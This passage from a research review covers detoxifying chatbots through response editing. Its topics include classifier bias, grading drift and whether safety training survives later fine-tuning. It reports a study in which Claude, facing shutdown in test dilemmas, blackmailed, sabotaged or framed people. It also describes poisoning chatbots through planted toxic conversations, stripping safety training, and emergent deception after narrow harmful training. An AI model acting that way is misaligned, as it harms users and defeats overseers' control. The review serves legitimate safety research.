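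Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, found the same pattern when they pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text after removing every document above a certain Perspective score. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. The resulting model was worse at predicting text in general, but its loss rose most for African American English and for text about women and some ethnic minorities. Only 0.07% of the unfiltered documents were in African American English, so the model would have had few examples to learn from even without filtering.

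Neither team tested replacement, which could do harm in another way. Suppose a user in the training data writes that they have just come out to their parents, and the reply is "I'm gay too, and mine took a while to get used to it." If a filter wrongly flags this exchange, deleting it removes one friendly example, but replacing the reply with a change of subject teaches the model to change the subject when someone comes out. Xu, Pathak and colleagues mention a similar fault in Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

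### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Those results are at least five years old, but the errors persist. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, an open classifier from the makers of Detoxify, and found that, on average, it scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English.

Many developers now use guard models, language models trained to judge whether a request or an answer is safe. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on web sentences that at least one older pretraining filter had flagged. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 44% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For Llama Guard, the figures were 38% and 22%.

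The sentences differed in more than the people they mentioned, so some of the extra flags may be correct. To check, the researchers asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 91% of the sentences the guard models flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the 500 because the systems disagreed on them, so this figure isn't an error rate for ordinary text.

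Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on HateCheck and its translations. They used hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to object to it. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless sentences the system flagged, and the second is the share of hateful ones it missed.

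| Language | Ordinary toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.8% / 42.1% | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| German | 51.8% / 40.0% | 31.0% / 15.9% | 65.4% / 5.5% |
| Arabic | 43.9% / 51.7% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 57.7% / 18.6% | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

The guard models miss very little implicit hate in English, which looks like real progress, although Perspective's figures come from other test sentences. They still make a lot of false alarms. The rates would be much lower in everyday conversation, where few sentences resemble hate so closely, and the developers built these models to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. (Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems, but none of its products was in the test.)

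A larger model helped in only some languages. The chance of ranking a hateful sentence above a harmless one rose on average in nine languages from 65% with the smallest Qwen3Guard to 81% with the 8-billion-parameter version. It reached only 59% in Arabic and stayed at 54% in Hindi. Guessing would give 50%.

For response editing, the most worrying errors may be those on replies that challenge hate. The smallest Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of such replies. A chatbot should learn from calm answers that quote an insult and object to it, but an edit based on these flags would replace most of them.

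### When one classifier selects and grades

A classifier's misses do more damage when the same classifier grades the trained model. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 test replies, of which 120 are open insults and 80 are sly ones. The classifier catches 90% of open insults and 10% of sly ones, both in the training data and in the chatbot's replies. The developer replaces every flagged training reply. Assume that the chatbot then produces fewer insults of each kind, in proportion to the share of that kind the developer replaced.

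| | Before editing | After editing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 120 | 12 | 90% |
| Sly insults | 80 | 72 | 10% |
| All insults | 200 | 84 | 58% |
| Flagged by the same classifier | 116 | 18 | 84% |
| Flagged by a separate grader that catches 60% of each kind | 120 | 50 | 58% |

The developer would report that toxic replies fell from 11.6% to 1.8%, when they really fell from 20% to 8.4%. The separate grader isn't very accurate, but it measures the proportional reduction correctly because it misses both kinds of toxic reply equally often.

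The distortion has a simple form. If the classifier's recall for one kind of insult is $r$, the edit leaves a share $1-r$ of those insults, and the same classifier flags a share $r$ of what is left. It therefore reports

$$r(1-r)$$

of the original number. This is never more than a quarter, however bad the classifier is. One that catches 5% of sly insults leaves 95% of them in place and reports less than 5%.

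The studies differ in how far they avoid this problem.

| Study | What selected the text to edit | What graded the result |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, baked-in safety | Meta's own classifiers | Human judges, and a classifier for replies to Reddit contexts |
| Galway | The team's own classifier | The same classifier, checked against labels for 50 replies per chatbot |
| Optimus | LLaMA-2-Chat, OpenAI's service or Perspective | A separate classifier |
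| Cringe loss | A safety classifier | The same classifier, with a check by Perspective |
| HSPD | Detoxify, which helps rank the rewrites | Detoxify |
| Generative Data Refinement | Nothing, since Gemini rewrote every pair | Perspective, on the dataset only |
| *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* | The model's own judgement | Perspective |
| Welbl and colleagues | Perspective | Perspective and human raters |

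The problem is clearest in HSPD, where no person checked Detoxify's grades. The large reductions in its tables are probably partly real, but nobody knows how much subtle toxicity Detoxify missed. In Galway, only the labels showed what the classifier had missed.

Grading a model with a different classifier from the one used to edit its training data isn't always an independent check. Detoxify's developers trained it on data from public competitions run by Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective, so the two classifiers probably make many of the same errors. Using one to edit the data and the other to grade the model would hide fewer errors than using a single classifier for both, but it wouldn't reveal the errors they share.

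Circular grading can also make a model look worse than it is. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate continuations that Perspective had scored above 0.75. When the continuations came from strongly detoxified models, the raters judged most of them harmless. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might have done little except make the model avoid that word.

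### Scores that change over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update, so the same text could get different scores in different years. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the prompts that Gehman and colleagues had published in 2020 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), and the number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

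Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. By one measure, 24 models changed rank, and one of OpenAI's moved from 35th to 23rd. Only 13 models' scores had changed, and the others changed rank because those 13 moved.

The drift can make a new method look better than an older one when it is not. The detoxification method UDDIA had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but the same outputs scored 23.6% a few months later. A new method that only matched UDDIA, if scored then and compared with the published figure, would have appeared to cut toxicity by 29%.

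Researchers can avoid this by rescoring the old and new outputs on the same day, but only until 31 December. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. People will be able to use the archive to compare other classifiers with Perspective, but not to get scores for new chatbot replies.

### Better ways to select and grade

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues think none of the obvious successors solves all of this. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name researchers use to call it. Guard models such as Llama Guard take their definition of harm from a prompt, so two teams using the same model with different prompts measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise fixed versions of open models,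 with any prompts and settings published.

A developer who edits responses should choose the edits with one classifier and grade the chatbot with another, preferably one trained on different labels. The developer should grade the untreated and edited chatbots at the same time, using the same version of the grading classifier, and publish the chatbots' replies so that others can rescore them when classifiers improve.

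People need to read some of the replies that the grader passed, as well as those it flagged, because any toxic replies it missed are among those it passed. If raters read 300 randomly chosen replies that the grader passed and find none of them toxic, the true share of toxic replies among those it passed is very likely below 1%. With 50 replies, the number that the Galway team checked, the same result would only show that the share is below about 6%.

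Testing a classifier for unfair treatment requires many texts from each language or dialect. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a classifier makes errors on 10% of texts in most languages or dialects, a test needs about 200 texts from each to reliably detect one with a 20% error rate, and about 800 to detect one with a 15% error rate. With only 100 texts from each of ten dialects, the best and worst error rates would differ by about 9 percentage points by chance, even if the classifier treated all ten equally.

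## Whether the improvement survives new situations and later training

Most experiments on response editing tested the chatbot straight after training, on contexts much like those in the training data. In use, a chatbot receives messages that its developer didn't foresee, and other people may fine-tune a published model again for their own purposes, so the improvement has to last in both cases.

### Harmless questions and long conversations

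Harmless messages can draw toxic replies too. Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, sent comments from 4chan's politics board to the 90-million-parameter BlenderBot, the size that the Galway team later used. They counted a comment or reply as toxic if Perspective scored it 0.5 or more. The chatbot gave a toxic reply to a harmless comment in 5.2% of all pairs and to a toxic comment in 3.2%, so about 62% of the toxic replies followed comments that Perspective had rated harmless. Toxic comments were more likely to draw a toxic reply (11.3%, compared with 7.3% for harmless ones), but harmless comments were much more common.

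Perspective probably rated some of these comments harmless when they were not. Many mentioned race, gender or politics, and Perspective often misses bigotry that contains no rude words. When the comments came from four Reddit forums, less than 1% of the pairs were a harmless comment with a toxic reply.

Si and colleagues also trained a language model to write harmless-looking messages that would provoke a chatbot. The most effective version of this model drew toxic replies from the largest BlenderBot they tested 10.6% of the time. When they tested defences, a safety filter held the rate for that BlenderBot to 1.2% but made the chatbot much less useful. Optimus's near-zero toxicity rate on harmless contexts is little evidence about replies to a calm question on immigration, because those contexts came from friendly chat.

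These were all single messages. Long conversations are harder, partly because people learn a bot's weaknesses, as Meta's crowdworkers did, and partly because a small risk per reply adds up. If each reply has a 1% chance of being toxic, a conversation with 50 replies has a 39% chance of containing a toxic one. Of the teams that edited training responses, only Meta's had people try to provoke the chatbot through whole conversations, and those lasted 14 turns.

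### Examples and reasons in *Teaching Claude Why*

The most detailed evidence on how safety training carries over to new situations concerns worse behaviour than insults. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude is an agent reading a company's emails, which reveal that someone there is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude sometimes blackmailed him. Before any extra training, Claude misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged across this dilemma and two others in which it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

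The researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it had behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then had Claude respond to such dilemmas with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty. They deleted the instruction before training on the new responses. Claude had behaved well in both sets, but it was more likely to discuss the ethical reasons in the new one. Training on the responses produced with the best instruction lowered the rate to about 3%.

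In the most efficient dataset, the users faced the dilemmas and Claude only gave advice. In one conversation, a security expert at a power company asks whether automatic defences against hackers should be allowed to affect more of the grid without human approval. Claude explains what the decision depends on and who should make it.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
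|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with reasons, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran separate automated audits for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained partly on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways. Still, it illustrates the danger of training on cases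 like the test, since a model can then do well on the test and still misbehave elsewhere.

Making the advice dataset involved editing responses, although the originals weren't toxic. After Claude drafted an answer, a second copy of Claude rewrote it to better fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. So two sets of acceptable answers to the same questions can have very different effects when used for training.

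It is less certain that the explanations caused the improvement. The extra instructions and the rewriting may also have changed the responses' tone, care and advice. A cleaner test would train a second model on the best responses with the explanations deleted. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

They also trained models on documents instead of conversations. Some documents discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. The same set of edited responses might likewise have different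 effects on different base models.

Other researchers have had less success with documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs with one trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The two models scored similarly on realistic tests of chat and agent work. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to the ones they described, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning.

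In December, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. But the best of these methods did generalise: they also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

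### What this suggests for edited replies

None of these experiments measured insults, so applying them to response editing is an inference. The replies that Meta and the Galway team put into their training data are civil but usually don't explain why. In this respect they resemble the 10,000 well-behaved transcripts, which cut Claude's misbehaviour by only a third. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on habits from pretraining. A chatbot trained on edited replies might do the same, and be civil only in the kinds of conversation that the data covers.

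But some evidence on toxicity suggests that training texts don't need to give reasons. HSPD's rewritten texts gave none, yet they reduced toxicity about disability, which the training texts hadn't covered. In Optimus, thousands of copies of one apology usually worked better than varied replies, some of which explained why the chatbot wouldn't go along with the user. Insults may be easier to unlearn broadly than blackmail, since the same words and tone recur in many situations. But both experiments tested models in contexts fairly close to the training data, where reasons would matter least.

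Adding a reason to every reply would also make conversation worse. Anna, who has burnt the rice, doesn't need to be told why insults are wrong. Reasons fit better in replies to hateful messages, where an objection is natural, or in separate documents like the ones Maini and colleagues used in pretraining. To find out whether reasons help, a developer could edit the same toxic responses with and without them, train a chatbot on each version, and test both on kinds of hostility missing from the training data.

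### Toxicity after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model more toxic even when the new data contains nothing offensive. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They used low-rank adaptation, a low-compute method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

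Each model then continued 2,400 prompts, 1,000 of them severely toxic. A classifier counted the toxic continuations, meaning those that abused a group, such as people of a particular religion or ethnic origin. The first column of figures is for the base model, before its developer had trained it to follow instructions and behave safely. Microsoft hadn't published base versions of its Phi models.

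| Model | Base model | Developer's chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | n/a | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | n/a | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models, and the small fall in Llama-2-7B could be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B lost almost 90% of the improvement their developers had achieved. On the severely toxic prompts alone, Gemma-2B's toxicity rose from 1.5% to 14.6%.

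Later fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Hawkins and colleagues also tested two popular versions of Llama-3.1-8B that others had adapted for Chinese and German, and found no clear change in toxicity. The experiment also doesn't show exactly why training on Dolly raised toxicity. The chat models may have often refused to continue a toxic prompt, or commented on it, and the new training may have made them more willing to continue. Fine-tuning the base models on Dolly as well would have shown whether this data raises toxicity in any model or only undoes safety training.

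None of these six models had been trained on edited responses. The most direct evidence on whether the effect of response editing survives later training still comes from Meta's baked-in BlenderBot, which lost its safety when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on friendly conversations, but not when they mixed evasive replies into the new data. The same precaution might have helped the models trained on Dolly, but whoever does the later fine-tuning has to know that it is necessary.

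The next study comes closer to current methods, though its models are small and old. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) worked with two sizes of GPT-2 and with Gemma 2B. In one test, they detoxified models in several ways, including DPO, the last stage of Optimus, and then trained them further on either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. They conclude that later training easily undoes detoxification by DPO and similar methods, while their own method, described below, resists it.

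Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Claude's improvement from training on documents about its constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, and its behaviour kept improving. But that later training also aimed to prevent harm, so it was a much easier test than training on an unrelated task.

### Suppressed or removed

A common explanation for these reversals is that safety training makes toxic replies less likely without removing the model's ability to produce them. The mathematics of ordinary fine-tuning makes this plausible. The model gives each possible next token $w$ a raw score $s_w$ and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a score is

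$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_w}=p(w)-y_w$$

where $y_w$ is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for all the others. Suppose an edited reply has "friend" where the model had expected "clown" with a probability of 0.2. The derivative for "clown" is 0.2, and training lowers its score. By the time the probability has dropped to 0.001, the derivative is 200 times smaller and the training has almost stopped acting on that word. If later fine-tuning happens to raise the score of "clown" by 3 relative to the alternatives, its odds grow by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, and it goes from one reply in 1,000 to about one in 50.

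Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the surviving ability inside GPT-2 medium. Each layer of this model contains 4,096 units. Unit $i$ adds a fixed list of numbers $v_i$ to the model's activations $x$, multiplied by a strength $m_i$:

$$m_i=g(x\cdot k_i)$$

Here $k_i$ is another fixed list, which determines what the unit responds to, and $g$ is a function that is close to zero for negative inputs and close to the input itself for larger positive ones. Some of the lists $v_i$ make swear words more likely. Subtracting one of these from the activations while the model was generating text lowered its average toxicity score on extreme prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

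DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208. It made the toxic units less active but hardly changed the units themselves. If $x\cdot k_i$ is 2 for a unit that promotes swear words, the unit adds about twice $v_i$ to the activations. If small changes elsewhere in the model bring $x\cdot k_i$ down to −1, the unit adds almost nothing, even though $k_i$ and $v_i$ have not changed. Lee and colleagues made the model toxic again by reactivating these units.

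Yang and colleagues' later study of DPO only partly supports this account. The most toxic neurons explained only a small share of the drop in toxicity, so bypassing a few toxic units can't explain the whole reduction.

Small parameter changes are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because fine-tuning can teach a model something new with small changes too. The return of toxicity after so little training, on data with no toxic examples, is stronger evidence. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B went back nearly to the level of their base models, as expected if fine-tuning on Dolly had only removed a restraint on toxicity. But losing a restraint can't by itself explain why Gemma-2B became more toxic than its base model, and Llama-2-7B should have become more toxic but didn't.

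If suppression is the problem, a lasting fix has to change how the model represents toxicity. Sepahvand and colleagues start from the same material as Optimus's last stage, a toxic and a harmless continuation of each prompt. A small classifier examines the model's activations at every token and tries to tell which continuation the token came from. Training then minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}-(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$$

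$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from those of the original model, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$ is the classifier's error, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Because of the minus sign, training changes the model to make the classifier fail. When the classifier can only guess, the activations at that layer no longer contain information about toxicity that it can use. With this method, the small version of GPT-2 had an average toxicity score of 0.096 on prompts like those in training, compared with 0.151 for DPO.

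A dialogue model needs to recognise abuse to respond to it well, and this approach could weaken that ability. A model that can't distinguish toxic from harmless continuations might also be worse at noticing that a user is insulting someone. Sepahvand and colleagues measured the loss of general ability on Wikipedia text, where this weakness wouldn't appear.

A second approach edits the model's parameters directly. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, compare a model's activations for matched toxic and harmless sentences, find the few directions in which they differ most, and remove those directions from the parameters. This takes far less data than DPO, but it depends on toxicity lying mainly in a few directions, and toxicity may be more spread out. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor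 results from a method similar to one used to make models forget dangerous knowledge, and attributes them to toxicity being distributed across many layers.

Whether the effect of response editing lasts depends on where the toxicity came from. If an edit keeps a kind of insult out of the fine-tuning data and the base model never learned it either, later training on harmless data can't bring it back. However, most base models learn some toxicity in pretraining, and edited replies probably only suppress it, so later training could bring it back.

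### When narrow harmful training spreads

Later training data may also contain harmful material unrelated to insults. A 2026 OpenAI paper on training models to have beneficial traits describes a series of findings, beginning in 2025, that models which learn one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. They may give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research. A proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and the narrow training favours a harmful one, which then determines what the model does elsewhere.

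If this is right, checking new fine-tuning data for toxic replies isn't enough to keep a chatbot civil, because data without insults could still make it hostile. The toxic replies that a classifier misses are also more worrying, because they could make the chatbot dishonest or lead it to give bad advice. Developers usually check only whether the chatbot has become more toxic, and a toxicity classifier isn't designed to detect these other problems.

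The explanation fits another of Anthropic's results. In a version of the sabotage dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems partly tied to the character it was playing. Companies routinely give a chatbot a new name and personality when they adapt someone else's model. They would do well to repeat the toxicity tests afterwards, even if they haven't changed the parameters.

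## The same methods used to make models more toxic

At the end of their paper on replacing unsafe replies, Ajayi and colleagues write that their technique is useful for detoxifying chatbots but that they "do not recommend its use to make a dialogue model more toxic". Shao and colleagues, whose HSPD method rewrites hate speech, warn of a different misuse, in which someone rewords harmful text so that it looks safe and gets past moderation. Each warning is one sentence long, and neither group estimates how much its method would help someone with bad intentions.

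Making a chatbot more toxic would mean running the method in reverse. Getting past moderation would mean using it exactly as designed.

### Why an edit has no built-in direction

To edit a dataset, a developer labels each reply safe or unsafe and replaces those with the unwanted label. The later steps don't depend on what the labels mean, and training makes the model more likely to produce whatever replies are in the data. If someone swapped the labels, the same program would train the model to give unsafe replies.

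Swapping the preference labels reverses the direction of training in direct preference optimization (DPO), the last stage of Optimus. For each pair of replies, DPO maximises $\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ grows as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the other one. Swapping the labels turns $z$ into $-z$. In the earlier worked example, where $z$ was 0.42, this would lower the same model's value from $\sigma(0.42) = 0.60$ to $\sigma(-0.42) = 0.40$.

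Methods that edit a model's parameters directly can also be used to add errors or correct them. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which changes a model's answer to one question while leaving its other answers alone. The researchers meant it for correcting mistakes, such as naming a prime minister who has left office. But in one test, a model judged whether factual statements were true, and the researchers chose the new verdicts at random, so about half of them must have been wrong. The edited model gave the new verdict more than 99% of the time, even when the researchers reworded the statement.

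MEND changes less of a model's behaviour than response editing does. On a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, its edits succeeded 89% of the time, and accuracy on other questions fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A harmful edit this narrow could easily escape a general test of the model, whereas testers would notice the insults from a chatbot trained on reversed responses. But MEND is poorly suited to changing how polite a chatbot is. On a smaller model, its success rate dropped from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 edits at once. Mitchell and colleagues also tested it on facts and short continuations of ordinary text, not on toxicity.

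In one respect, response editing is easier to use to make a chatbot toxic than to make it civil. A developer who wants a civil chatbot has to worry about the toxic replies that the detector misses. In Optimus, these did a lot of damage when the detected replies were only filtered out. Someone who wants a toxic chatbot can be much less thorough, because the chatbot is still toxic if only half its replies are.

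### Toxic replies planted by users

An attacker can make a chatbot more toxic without controlling its training data. Some chatbots continue to learn from their conversations with users, who can misbehave on purpose. Microsoft's Tay learned this way, and the company had to take it off Twitter soon after its launch because users had made it toxic.

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, measured how much damage such users could do. They simulated attacks on two small chatbots, one built on BART and the other a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot. The attacker could only talk to the chatbot, which was later trained on the conversations. The table shows how often each chatbot then gave a toxic reply to a harmless message. "Random" means the attacker used toxic text unrelated to the conversation. "Fitted" means the attacker wrote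 toxic replies to suit the conversation, and the table gives the result for the more effective of two kinds.

| Conversations with planted toxicity | BART, random | BART, fitted | BlenderBot, random | BlenderBot, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 0.58% | 3.42% | 0.28% | 2.66% |
| 30% | 1.52% | 21.98% | 0.56% | 7.60% |

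When 1% of the conversations contained planted toxicity, at most one reply in 500 was classified as toxic. The true rates are probably about 1.5 times as high, because the classifier detected only 66% of toxic text. Even at the measured rate, a popular service would send up to 2,000 toxic replies per million. But an attacker would have to hold an enormous number of conversations to make up 1% of such a service's total.

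Getting a model to give toxic replies to toxic messages takes less planted text than getting it to give them to harmless ones. As with the filtered data in Optimus, the effect depends on how many civil answers to the same kind of message the model has learned from, and a chatbot has learned from thousands of civil answers to harmless messages.

The wording of the planted replies affected how often the chatbots were toxic. At 30%, the fitted replies in the table made each chatbot toxic about 14 times as often as random toxic text did. But the other kind of fitted reply produced toxicity rates of only about 2% on both chatbots, so fitting the conversation doesn't fully explain the difference.

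BlenderBot resisted the attack better than the BART chatbot. Weeks and colleagues attribute this to BlenderBot's earlier fine-tuning on conversations chosen for traits such as empathy. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the two chatbots also differ in size and pretraining.

Researchers have also deliberately reversed a safety method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reverse Constitutional AI* and measured more toxic output. They present this as a way to produce material for testing and improving safety training, but they did not systematically evaluate whether training on the material makes models safer.

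### Public models without safety training

Many people already remove the safety training from chat models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, from at least 1,055 accounts. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers. An AI model sorted the search results, and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the figures are approximate.

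Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, gave 20 modified models unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation and advice on committing crimes. The models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Model size made little difference.

These studies measure obedience rather than rudeness. A model that no longer refuses requests will write insults when a user asks for them, but it won't necessarily insult users in ordinary conversation. The people who adapt these models mostly seem to want obedience too. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend these models, and the largest groups were general chatbots (37%), cybersecurity tools (16%) and document processing (16%). It classed a quarter of the applications as openly malicious, meaning that they were designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud.

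There is also some evidence that people filter training data in reverse, deleting the responsible answers and keeping the rest. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 39 datasets on Hugging Face whose descriptions indicated that someone had removed content reflecting human ethics. That is few compared with the thousands of modified models, although dataset descriptions probably don't reveal every case.

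In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of modified models, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Anyone can download such software from the public websites Hugging Face and GitHub, although one member said it was available on "kind of the black market".

### Toxic models built as tools

Some detoxification methods require a deliberately toxic model. HSPD uses a small model trained on hate speech to find words that the rewriter should avoid. In Adversarial DPO, Kim and Lee first train a chatbot that can write toxic replies on request, then train it to avoid them.

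Kim and Lee's main ethical concern is that someone might deploy this intermediate chatbot. A malicious person could exploit it, and an ordinary user might trigger its toxicity by accident. They recommend thorough monitoring of what the model may write before deployment, and strict rules on its use.

In their tests, only 0.1% of the intermediate chatbot's replies in friendly conversation were toxic, compared with 13.3% on the adversarial test contexts. A developer who downloaded the chatbot and tried it on everyday topics would probably notice nothing wrong.

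Developers have little reason to publish the intermediate chatbot, since people who want a civil chatbot need only the finished one. Before publishing the finished chatbot, developers should also check whether it still writes toxic replies on request. Its low toxicity rate doesn't show this, because the rate was measured without asking the chatbot for toxic replies.

Keeping the weights of HSPD's helper model private would provide little protection. Shao and colleagues have published their code, and the helper has only half a billion parameters, so a person with the code could train another one without much computing power. Publishing the weights would also bring little benefit, because the helper made almost no difference when used with a larger rewriter. The helper isn't much of a threat as a chatbot, since far more capable models without safety training are already public.

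Researchers can sometimes avoid building a toxic model, for example by training with the Cringe loss or by prompting a strong language model to do the rewriting.

### How much detoxification research adds to the risk

The best argument against worrying about these papers is that nobody has ever needed them to make a model toxic. Toxic conversations are plentiful, and ordinary fine-tuning on them is enough. In the Optimus experiment, this fine-tuning produced a chatbot that gave toxic answers to more than half of the toxic contexts. Removing safety training is also cheap. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of it from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

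The refinements in detoxification papers are also less useful for making models more toxic. In Optimus, DPO mainly reduced the toxicity that remained after replacement. Those last few percentage points matter to a developer who needs a reliably civil chatbot, but someone who wants an abusive one probably doesn't need it to be abusive in every reply.

Training a model to be consistently toxic can be difficult. When Weeks and colleagues trained a chatbot on toxic comments for their attack, it gave toxic replies to harmless messages only 40% of the time. They found it easier to use an existing language model without further training. This suggests that the general abilities of language models matter more for producing toxic replies than methods developed for detoxification.

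The opposing argument is that even a known technique can do more harm once someone automates it. 10a Labs gives the example of a free program that appeared in November 2025 and removes a model's safety training automatically, without editing any conversations. People published about 89 modified models a month in the 22 months before it appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts publishing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

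The program accounted for only part of the increase. A little over half of the new models came from it, and people apparently made the other 150 or so a month by other means, which is still well above the earlier 89. Some of those may also have come from the program, because 10a Labs could not always tell which technique a publisher had used. The number of applications had begun to grow quickly months earlier, when modified models became easier to install. Still, the figures show that convenience matters, so a detoxification paper that comes with a finished, easily reversible program could add more risk than one that only describes an idea.

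Editing methods may also produce text that is more useful to an attacker than raw abuse. Weeks and colleagues' results partly support this, since toxic replies that suited the conversation could be far more effective than random ones. However, forums already contain enormous numbers of toxic replies in their original conversations. They rarely contain both a toxic and a civil reply to the same message, which is the kind of pair DPO requires. None of the experiments discussed here measured how much such pairs would add to ordinary training on toxic replies.

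Fluent rewriting is a more serious concern because its misuse is close to its intended use. HSPD chooses rewrites that a toxicity classifier scores as harmless and that stay close to the original meaning. Someone who wants to spread hateful claims on a moderated website needs the same kind of rewrite. HSPD's antisemitic example showed that a hateful claim can survive the rewrite, and polite wording may help it persuade more readers.

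Even here, the paper probably adds little, since a strong language model can already produce polite rewrites without any special method. Moderation has also improved, at least in English, where the best guard models in Sabadin and colleagues' tests missed little of the hate speech that contained no slurs. Polite rewording is likely to get past moderation more often in the languages where those models missed much more.

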